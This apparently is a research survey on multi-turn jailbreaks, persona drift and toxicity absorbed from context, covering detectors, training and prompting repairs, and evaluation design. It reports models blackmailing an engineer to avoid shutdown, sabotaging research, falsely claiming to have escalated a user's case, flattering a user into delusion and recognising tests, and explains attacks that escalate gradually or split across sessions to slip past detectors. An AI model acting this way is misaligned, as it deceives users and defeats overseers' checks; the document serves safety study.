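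The benchmark's best-known figures, 54.0% for a small DeepSeek model and 34.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, are its lead, in percentage points, over the next-best multi-turn dataset. They don't measure single-turn attacks. They also depend on which model judges the answers. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, counted 83.3% of the attacks on the DeepSeek model as successful, but GPT-4o-mini counted only 26.6%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the 54-point lead shrinks to about 3. People who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's answers found both judges unreliable. Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the answers they labeled harmless, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs only 13.4% of the time.

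Attackers with several turns may also do better simply because they get more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks while fixing the number of turns, retries and strategies, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. Testing whether the conversation itself matters therefore requires a control in which the attacker has just as many turns but doesn't use them to prepare the request.

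### Organised intent and accumulated context

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the 4chan experiment, reports a test with such a control. The test compares two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long history weakens a model's safety regardless of how it is organised. The organisation hypothesis is that the attacker succeeds by arranging the harmful aim across the turns.

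The team put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways: asking directly, repeating the request with minor rewording after each refusal, and leading up to the request from harmless related topics. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Organised conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
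| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Organised conversations raised the success rate by 39 to 62 percentage points, while repeated requests of comparable length raised it by only 2 to 6.

A second test on seven models kept the number of turns fixed and varied the preparatory questions. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more sensitive, compared with 46% when mild questions were repeated and 48% when the order was random. On three of the seven models, however, the steady increase only tied with one of the alternatives. Li and colleagues conclude that the results are "consistent with" the way the questions are organised contributing to success, beyond the amount of context.

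These results suggest that not every failure in a long conversation is persona drift. If pressure over many turns were enough to wear down the assistant's character and make it comply, repeated requests should have worked much better than a single one. The organised conversations instead gave the final request a context that made it look reasonable. A model can comply with such a request while staying entirely in character, because its developer trained it to help with reasonable requests. Strengthening Milo's persona as a travel assistant, for example, would not obviously stop it from answering questions about airports.

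But neither test measured the models' personas. An organised conversation might also change the model's character, particularly since drift depended on content in earlier experiments. The tests do show that length and persistence alone explain little of the harm in these attacks.

Persistence weakened safety far more in another experiment. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful aims, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the aim. Llama Guard classified 85% to 100% of the first replies as safe, but 38% to 61% of the sixth and 15% to 44% of the fifty-first. The user's messages generally became safer over the same period, so the harmfulness of the latest message cannot explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that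 earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the context, make further concessions more likely.

This looks like evidence for accumulation, but the simulated user wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so the attack may have been organised as well as long. Salmani and Lewis also warn that a message Llama Guard rates as safe may still advance the harmful aim indirectly. Because the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, some late replies may also have repeated harmful content from the model's earlier ones. That would resemble absorbed toxicity more than a change of character. The experiment measured only whether replies were safe, so it cannot separate these explanations.

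### Single-prompt detectors in a conversation

Many safety detectors look for harmful intent in one message at a time. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, GradSafe, on attacks that spread their intent over several turns. GradSafe calculates how a model's weights would need to change to make a reply of "Sure" more likely, and compares this change with the one typical of unsafe prompts. The team applied it to the user's messages, one at a time or in groups, and scored each conversation by its highest-scoring message or group.

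The table reports the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attacks | Harmless conversations | User turns scored together | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Synthetic | 3 | 0.98 |
| Written by people | Real | 3 | 0.76 |
| Written by people | Real | 1 | 0.81 |
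| Automated, gradual | Real | 1 | 0.50 |
| Automated, gradual | Real | 3 | 0.31 |

The detector seemed nearly perfect on synthetic conversations but would be useless in practice. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations, it flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

An AUC of 0.31 means GradSafe usually rated the gradual attacks as safer than ordinary chats. Their wording was neutral, and the harmful content typically appeared only in the model's replies, which GradSafe does not read. These attacks fit the disguised request well. The users' messages contained little harmful text for the model to copy, so absorption from the context is an unlikely explanation. Llama Guard 3 did even worse, with an AUC of 0.15 for groups of three turns, but it was given only the users' messages here and normally reads the replies too.

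Giving such a detector more of the conversation does not reliably help. With Llama 3.1, GradSafe's AUC on the human-written attacks fell from 0.81 for single turns to 0.74 for all the user's messages together, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. With Qwen 2.5, using all the user's messages worked best, but the AUC was still only 0.59. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports a similar problem when a small version of Llama Guard 3 checked replies. With the threshold set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, adding the history let more attacks through in five of six datasets. In one of them, the share of attacks that got through rose from 47.6% to 73.1%.

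### Detectors designed for whole conversations

A detector trained on conversations can use the history much better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first summarises each turn separately. A second stage compares the summaries and can return to individual words in any turn. The team, at the security company Zscaler, tested it on 14,038 conversations.

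| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first stage, turns averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both versions use the same first stage. The version that relates turns to each other caught about 16 more attacks in every hundred than the averaging version, and raised fewer false alarms. The four-turn result is harder to interpret because that detector used both a different model and less of the conversation. Some of the synthetic attacks in the test also followed the same strategies as the training data for the team's detector, which may have improved its results.

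About half of the attacks in that training data belong to a category called "framing and disguise". This includes "persona adoption", in which the user, not the model, adopts a persona, for example by claiming to be a journalist. The detector therefore learns a lot about disguised requests and perhaps very little about the model's own character. Under the team's labels, a conversation in which Milo invents a marriage would count as safe.

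Conf-Guard, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, decides after each turn whether to stop the conversation. Its threshold comes with a statistical guarantee. Given $n$ example attacks and a target $\gamma$, the method chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least a share

$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,\gamma$$

of the examples before the user sees a harmful reply. With 60 examples and a target of 90%, it has to stop 55 of them. A new attack from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time.

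Stopping every conversation immediately would also satisfy the guarantee, so the share of harmless conversations stopped matters just as much. When Conf-Guard stopped 5% of harmless conversations, it let through 12.5% of the automated attacks in one dataset, but 47.2% of human-written attacks on a model instructed to be compliant. The guarantee also assumes that future attacks resemble the examples. In tests with attack strategies missing from the examples, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

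Some attacks leave too little evidence in any single conversation to detect them reliably. Li and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful aim across separate sessions and combine the answers elsewhere. In their survey, they analyse these attacks without testing them and conclude that a reliable detector would have to link the sessions. Milo could stay in character and give only harmless answers in every session, showing neither absorbed toxicity nor persona instability, and the user would still end up with harmful material.

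## Whether a repair for one failure also repairs the other

If absorbed toxicity and persona instability have separate causes, repairing the cause of one should not repair the other. Researchers have tested many repairs but have nearly always measured only the failure they wanted to fix.

A developer can change the training text, adjust the weights with further training, alter activations while the model runs, change the context, or limit how people use the product. The table lists repairs of each kind. In one of them, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on conversations in which the model gives ethical advice. "Untested" means that whoever measured a repair's effect on one failure did not measure its effect on the other.

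| Where it acts | Repair | Failure it targets | Measured effect | Tested on the other failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keeping only safe text (Maini and colleagues) | Toxicity | Harmful requests fulfilled after maths training rose from 38.8% to 43.8% | Untested |
| Training data | Rewriting harmful text (Maini and colleagues) | Toxicity | The same rate fell to 20.0% | Untested |
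| Training data | Delaying the rewritten text (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*) | Toxicity | Usually safest with a start 20% or 60% of the way through | Untested |
| Weights | Preference training of the 4chan model | Toxicity | Toxicity score fell from 46.08 to 13.02 | Untested |
| Weights | Retraining on good examples (Wang and colleagues) | A harmful character | Misaligned answers fell to 0.5% or less | Untested on copied text |
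| Weights | Training on ethical advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | Blackmail and sabotage | Misaligned actions fell from 22% to about 1% | Untested on both |
| Activations | Medium steering of the 4chan model | Toxicity | Toxicity score fell from 46.08 to 14.28 | Untested |
| Activations | Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | Persona instability | Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% | Partly: harmful answers, but not copied text |
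| Context | An anchor (*ContextEcho*) | Persona instability | Persona score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 | Untested |
| Context | Repeating the persona (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*) | Persona instability | Drift slowed by 22% to 38% | Untested |
| Context | Instructions tailored to the drift (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*) | Persona instability | Drift slowed by 87% | Untested |
| Context | Restoring Paul's missing description | Persona instability | Worked in 10 of 10 sessions | Untested |
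| Product limits | Bing's cap of five turns | Persona instability | Microsoft's announcement gave no figure | Untested |

"Toxicity" is a loose label for some of these rows. Maini and colleagues, for example, counted how often a model fulfilled harmful requests, which it can do without copying anything.

Activation capping has come closest to being tested on both failures, because Lu and colleagues designed it to keep a model in character and then counted harmful answers. But the jailbreaks in their test caused harm by changing that character. If Milo repeated "vermin" from a forum page in its usual cheerful voice, its activations might already be near the Assistant's end of the axis, and capping would then change nothing.

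### When to start during pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* follows up the work on rewriting harmful text and shares two of its researchers, Maini and Goyal. The earlier work added the rewritten text from the start of training. The new study varied when the safety material was introduced, using models with 1.7 billion parameters pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through, and then on a mixture that included the safety material. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

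The safety material included the same kinds of rewritten pages and refusal dialogues as the earlier work. In one version, the team also scattered a warning tag through harmful text, with a 5% chance of a tag at each position. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when text is turning harmful. The team used these predictions in SafeBeam, a procedure where the model develops ten continuations at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

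With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, both straight after pretraining and after training as assistants. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. After further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, the model that started at about 20% stayed safest. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best in all three tests, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means.

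The results were different for attacks generated by an algorithm that searches for text to make a model comply. SafeBeam worked much better against these attacks with a start at 20% or 60% than at 0%, while the starting point made no noticeable difference to ordinary generation. A developer therefore needs to know how the model will generate text and which attacks matter most before choosing a starting point.

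Starting early did not make the models less capable. Models that started at 0% averaged 37.2% accuracy on seven standard tests, compared with 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% at 60%. With ordinary generation, the models that started early were also slightly more likely to help with harmless requests. Probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that started at 0%, but, as with the 4chan models, this did not make their output safer with ordinary generation.

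The models differed in the amount of safety material as well as its timing, since a model that starts at 0% is trained on more of it than one that starts at 60%. If quantity explained everything, safety should have fallen steadily as the start moved later, and it did not. Still, a cleaner experiment would give every model the same amount of material and change only when it appears. The team suggests that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, but did not test this explanation.

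The refusal dialogues might also affect the persona, since they show the model an assistant long before post-training. This early exposure could make the assistant character harder to displace, or it could make no difference. The tests covered responses to harmful and harmless requests, and the maths test showed whether refusals survive more training. Neither measured whether the character survives a long conversation, for example by checking what the model says about itself after fifty messages.

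### When to remind a model of its persona

The obvious repair for a persona that fades during a conversation is to repeat the instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek also played the friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's.

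After every four turns, the same four models acted as judges and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any reminder, the distractible student became largely attentive, with the average total falling from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

The team tried two fixed reminders: the complete persona description and a two-sentence instruction to remember it. Some conversations received the reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. Others received it only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points from its value at turn 4. In a final condition, also triggered by the score, another model compared the current ratings with the early ones and wrote a short instruction about the symptoms that had changed. Every message stayed in the context only for the student's next reply.

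The table gives the average loss per rating from turn 8 onwards, when the messages could begin to have an effect.

| Message | Timing | Points lost per rating | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.39 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Scheduled | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When the score moved | 1.74 | 27% |
| Complete persona | Scheduled | 1.56 | 35% |
| Complete persona | When the score moved | 1.47 | 38% |
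| Tailored instruction | When the score moved | 0.32 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the persona drifted had no clear advantage over sending them on a schedule. The difference was 0.11 points per rating, with a margin of error of about 0.18. It also took more reminders, because the score moved so often that the typical conversation received four or five fixed reminders instead of three. This kind of trigger also acts only after the persona has slipped. A higher threshold might be more selective, but it would let the persona slip further before it acted.

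The complete description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but its effect was brief. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.82 points between ratings when the description had just appeared and fell by 5.19 when it had not. The second figure includes the early decline before any reminder, so it exaggerates the contrast. The anchor in *ContextEcho* kept its effect on persona questions for about 100 messages, perhaps because it stayed in the context, though the persona was also much easier to maintain.

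The tailored instruction's 87% is impressive but hard to interpret. The model that wrote the instructions could see the ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges would rate again. If the student had stopped fidgeting, an instruction to fidget could restore the score, whether or not the student had become more convincing overall. This condition also combined several advantages, including a second model and access to the recent conversation. Even so, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9 over the whole conversation, partly because much of the decline came before the first instruction.

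Developers can also train a model to hold a role. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Abdulhai and colleagues reduced inconsistency by more than 55% with reinforcement learning over several turns. Prompts are cheaper than training and work on models whose weights are not public.

None of this shows how repeating a persona affects toxicity, and with some personas it could increase it. In two of three models, Reani and colleagues' sarcastic characters became less harmful as they drifted back towards the default. Repeating the sarcastic instructions every few turns would probably have preserved the character and much of the harm. But if Milo's persona is polite, reminding it to be polite might make it less likely to repeat an insult from a forum page. The effect on toxicity would then depend on what the persona is like rather than how stable it is.

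### Training a character

Repeating instructions doesn't change the model's default character. Kutasov and colleagues tried to change it after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent with access to company email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and can blackmail him over an affair. The team's main measure was the average result of three such tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

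The most direct repair was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated new answers using instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set cut it to about 1%. The assistant behaved well in both the original and the new answers, so the improvement seems to come from the reasons it gave.

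Training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice achieved about the same result as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the assistant only talks about it. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. This improved the answers and mattered a great deal, as the misalignment rate without it was 19%.

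The team also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared directly with the 1% from advice, because it covers only blackmail and the training started from a model without the usual post-training. Many of the stories were unrelated to blackmail and showed an AI keeping calm in a difficult conversation or setting a boundary with a user. They also narrated the character's thoughts. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

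These methods worked better than direct training outside the original tests. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on the test-like dilemmas did not bring a similar improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Direct training can therefore make a test useless without doing much about the problem the test was meant to detect.

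Blackmail of this kind may have something in common with both failures, although it is not a copied slur or a gradual change during a conversation. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the model read the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected a fictional AI to act. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI another name, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the model learned the behaviour from stories in its corpus and left its trained persona when it acted that way. Stories about well-behaved AIs could then reduce both failures by changing how the model behaves outside that persona. Character training is the most plausible shared repair in the table, but the experiments did not test whether it stops a model from repeating abuse or inventing a marriage.

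Training on the constitution also seems not to instill the character fully. After this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### How far character training generalizes

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), of the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

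The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "often" allows for exceptions and Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many datasets. Their direct training is a good example of what Lindsey describes. They also experimented mostly on older and smaller models, and warned that the methods might work less well as models become more capable.

The accounts may also concern different degrees of transfer. Moving from advice about a dilemma to action in one is a large change of format, but both involve ethical choices. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found similar transfer on a larger scale. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits lasting several turns and on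 models up to 4.7 times larger. These results show that a repair for deception can reduce deception in new settings, but not that it makes a model's persona more stable or the model less likely to repeat a slur.

Perhaps training transfers well between situations that call for the same kind of judgement, especially when the examples explain the reasons, but poorly to the model's character as a whole. One could test this by training a model on ethical advice and then checking how it behaves in situations less and less like the training examples: a dilemma with tools, a dilemma under another name, a long conversation about a divorce, and a request to summarise an abusive page. If only the dilemmas improved, Lindsey's description would fit even the best current methods. If the divorce conversation also improved, the poor results elsewhere would more likely reflect poor training data.

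### Two repairs in the wrong place

Some repairs cannot work on the other failure, whatever an experiment might find, because they change the wrong part of the system. A model with weights $\theta$ and context $c$ gives the reply $y$ with probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid c).$$

Clearing the conversation resets only the context $c$, while retraining the model on filtered data changes only its weights $\theta$.

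Suppose that Milo's model learned a slur for the people of some town during pretraining and uses it in one of every 2,000 opening replies about the place. Once the slur is in the conversation, the model copies it more readily, say in one reply out of ten. Clearing the conversation brings the rate back down to one in 2,000 but no lower, because the model learned the slur in pretraining. The travel company may mistakenly conclude from this improvement that the conversation was the source. If 10,000 people ask about the town every day, about five will still get the slur in the first reply. For the same reason, a new chat would not have removed GPT-4o's flattery.

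Filtering would also fail to fix the fault in Paul, the agent whose software left out its description after the first turn. Removing toxic text from the corpus would not give the model this agent's name or history. A model trained only on courteous text would still have introduced itself courteously as Claude, as the existing model did. The developer could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on Paul's past conversations, but that would add a persona to the weights rather than filter toxic text out of the training data.

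Clearing the conversation would have appeared to work on Paul for only one reply. The description would have been missing again by the second message of the new session.

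## What an evaluation must include to catch both failures

The faults a test can find depend on what the tester varies, such as the request, the length of the conversation or the software, and on what the grader looks at. Ten thousand separate prompts full of slurs would not have exposed the fault in Paul's software, and neither would the first reply of a new session.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it varies | What it grades | Absorbed toxicity | Persona instability |
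|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts scored for toxicity | The request and any text supplied with it | One reply | Catches it if the prompt supplies or triggers the toxic text | Misses changes that need a conversation |
| Simulated long conversations | The user, subject and length | Every reply, or the whole transcript | Catches it only if toxic text comes up | Catches changes that show in the replies, if the grader looks for them |
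| Identity questions on a copy of a session | The history before the question | How the model describes itself | Misses it | Catches changes that the questions cover |
| Activation monitoring | Nothing, as it runs alongside any conversation | Position along a direction such as the Assistant Axis | Misses it when the model stays in character | Catches moves away from the Assistant, including requested ones |
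| Checks of the deployed software | New and resumed sessions, searches, memory | The text that reaches the model, and the reply | Catches toxic pages that the software fetches | Catches missing persona instructions |

Single prompts work well for testing absorbed toxicity because they are easy to rerun without the offending text. If Milo still calls the locals vermin after that text is removed, the model probably learned the word in training.

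Simulated conversations can start from real incidents, which keeps their subjects close to real life. According to MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot had worsened someone's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition. A co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and an AI model then sorted the conversations by type of harm. But the press mostly reports dramatic cases, so the 18 are unlikely to include a slow change of tone that nobody complained about.

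The identity questions in *ContextEcho* range from experience and preferences to the model's view of itself as a programmer. However, they measure what a model says about itself when asked, and nobody asked Milo whether it had been married. If asked in a copy of that conversation, Milo might correctly call itself a travel assistant, even though it kept talking about Lisbon in the original. A grader therefore needs to read the ordinary replies as well.

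Activation monitoring could detect the change without asking the chatbot any questions, but a persona monitor gives little information about content. When Lu and colleagues analysed 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the directions that distinguish personas accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. They think the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the replies. A cheerful reply containing the word "vermin" could therefore get a normal reading.

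Checking the software is the quickest way to find a fault like Paul's. An engineer can log what reaches the model on each turn and search it for the persona description, without needing a judge or a simulated user. The check has to cover resumed sessions and shortened histories as well as new chats, because the software reassembles the context at those points and may leave something out.

### Flags in a million-word conversation

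The case of Allan Brooks is evidence that a detector that grades one message at a time can be useful in a long conversation. Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

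In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which run to more than a million words. He used classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released publicly as part of research with MIT. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers detected "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and affirmation of his "uniqueness" in more than 90%.

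A toxicity classifier would have passed most such messages, since telling someone he is a genius is not rude. A flattery detector could have raised an alarm, and with so many messages flagged, the first flags must have come early. Per-message detectors can therefore catch some of the harm in a long conversation, if the harm shows in individual messages and someone has built a detector for it.

The percentages are less useful for diagnosis because they are averages. They can't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable over the weeks (persona drift) or flattered Brooks from the first day, as the April version of GPT-4o did with everyone. A developer would also need to know how often the classifiers flag ordinary conversations. If they flag a third of replies to students' homework questions, a single flag means little, though 85% over hundreds of messages would still stand out.

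Someone also has to act on the flags. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff describing severe psychological effects. After some automated messages, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI said that the conversations had involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

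ChatGPT also misdescribed its own abilities. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, it claimed to be escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI, and a few hours later it claimed to have submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor see whether automatic flags exist. A toxicity test would miss these false claims, but asking the model about its abilities could catch them. Asking the same question in a fresh chat would show whether the long conversation caused the claims or the model always made them. Adler recommends regularly testing whether chatbots are honest about their abilities and giving them an up-to-date list of their features.

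Some harm shows only across many messages. *Who’s in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, describes an AI that wrote ready-to-send romantic messages for users, down to the emojis and timing, in conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Any one of these messages would be ordinary writing help. A grader would have to read the whole conversation to notice that the user might no longer be writing any of their own. The messages are neither toxic nor out of character, so an evaluation could catch both failures and still miss this harm.

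### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. If each conversation is independent and the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For this to reach 95% with $p = 0.001$, a tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

conversations, or about 3,000. With only 100, the chance of seeing the failure is below 10%. The calculation also shows how to read a clean result. If 3,000 conversations contain no failure, the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000, but it need not be zero.

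A single-turn test can't find a failure that starts only after turn 10, however many prompts it uses. If the failure affects 1 in 1,000 conversations longer than ten turns, the tester needs about 3,000 of those conversations to have a good chance of seeing it. At 20 turns each, that is 60,000 replies to grade.

Imperfect judges further increase the number of conversations needed. If a judge recognises only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many conversations, about 6,000. These would contain about six failures, of which the judge would catch three. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the conversations without failures, somebody would have to find those three among roughly 60 false alarms.

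Independent tests are also hard to create. The 2,000 scenarios that MIT Media Lab describes came from 18 cases, so they cover fewer unforeseen situations than 2,000 unrelated ones would. Copying one long session at many points saves money, but the copies aren't independent of one another.

Serious failures can be rarer than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released in September, describes a run of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of them (0.063%). At that rate, a run of 1,000 such tasks would have had a 53% chance of producing no flags.

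Conversations with people in crisis are rarer still in a random sample. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. A tester who drew messages at random would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including one, and the chatbot might answer that one well. Yet OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed such signs in a given week, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users.

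Testers therefore choose difficult cases. This makes failures much easier to find, but the failure rate in the test is no longer an estimate of how often users encounter them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic test

OpenAI's basic test for GPT-6 Astra uses difficult conversations modelled on real ones and checks whether the model's replies break company policy. In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets on emotional reliance and mental health, graded by language models. Because some problems appear only over long exchanges, OpenAI also tested Astra with simulated users who react to its replies, in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. An October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a separate MentalHealthBench alongside these simulated conversations.

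A test for emotional reliance would probably catch Milo begging a user to stay. It might miss the claim of a marriage in Lisbon, which is false and out of character but does not obviously encourage dependence.

OpenAI scores the simulated conversations by the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If the model wrote 30 replies in every conversation and one reply in each broke a policy, the score would be 96.7%, even though every simulated user had received a bad reply. The share of conversations without any violation is more informative for a failure that appears late and does its damage in one message.

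OpenAI's prompt injection tests come closest to Milo's forum page. They put malicious instructions into third-party content and check whether the model obeys them. The model's defence success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But the forum page contains only an insult and no instruction, so a model could ignore every injected command and still show absorbed toxicity by repeating "vermin".

The card also covers part of how a model describes itself. In one test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, with a search tool that doesn't work, and checks whether the model reports the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also tests for false reports of completed actions or tool access during coding. Both kinds of failure resemble ChatGPT's false promises to Brooks, though neither test comes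 after weeks of conversation.

The method used in the run of 54,218 tasks could also test personas. OpenAI took real coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra write a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI then looked for misaligned actions. A persona test could replay the same histories and also check whether the model still presented itself as intended.

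Anthropic's June 2026 system card likewise separates single-turn from multi-turn tests of harmful requests, and has further sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and bias. In July, Anthropic added a multi-turn test on elections for Claude Opus 5.

A model's safety results can depend on the length of the test, and a single score can hide the difference. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

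Anthropic also tests its models on claude.ai, its own website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions. These instructions improved the handling of harmful requests for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared the website with direct access to the model without a system prompt, and the website did better in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. This comparison is partly a check of the deployed software, and it also shows how a fault like Paul's could do harm, because if the software dropped the instructions after the first turn, the model would handle harmful requests less well.

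The tests above mostly measure harm, misuse or dishonesty. None of them measures whether a model keeps its character when losing it causes no immediate harm, so a model that tells a user about its own wedding could still do well on all of them.

### When a model suspects a test

The sampling calculation assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would with a real user, but recent models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra in six environments. According to OpenAI, references to a possible evaluation appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

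Suppose a model fails in 1 of 1,000 ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test, and it detects half of all tests. The tester then sees a failure in about 1 of 2,000 test conversations, and needs about 6,000 conversations rather than 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model detects exactly those test scenarios that would otherwise provoke the failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

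Anthropic had this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. It declined to publish full results from scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often wrote that it recognised a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). All the scenarios were variants of three stories, so Anthropic expected that the model usually recognised them even when it didn't write that it had. More varied scenarios would be harder to recognise and would also help with independence.

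Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated security exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, and that its reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was a simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. Similarly, in a persona test, a model that treats a lonely user's messages as fiction may play along, and the grader would record a change of character that a real user might never see.

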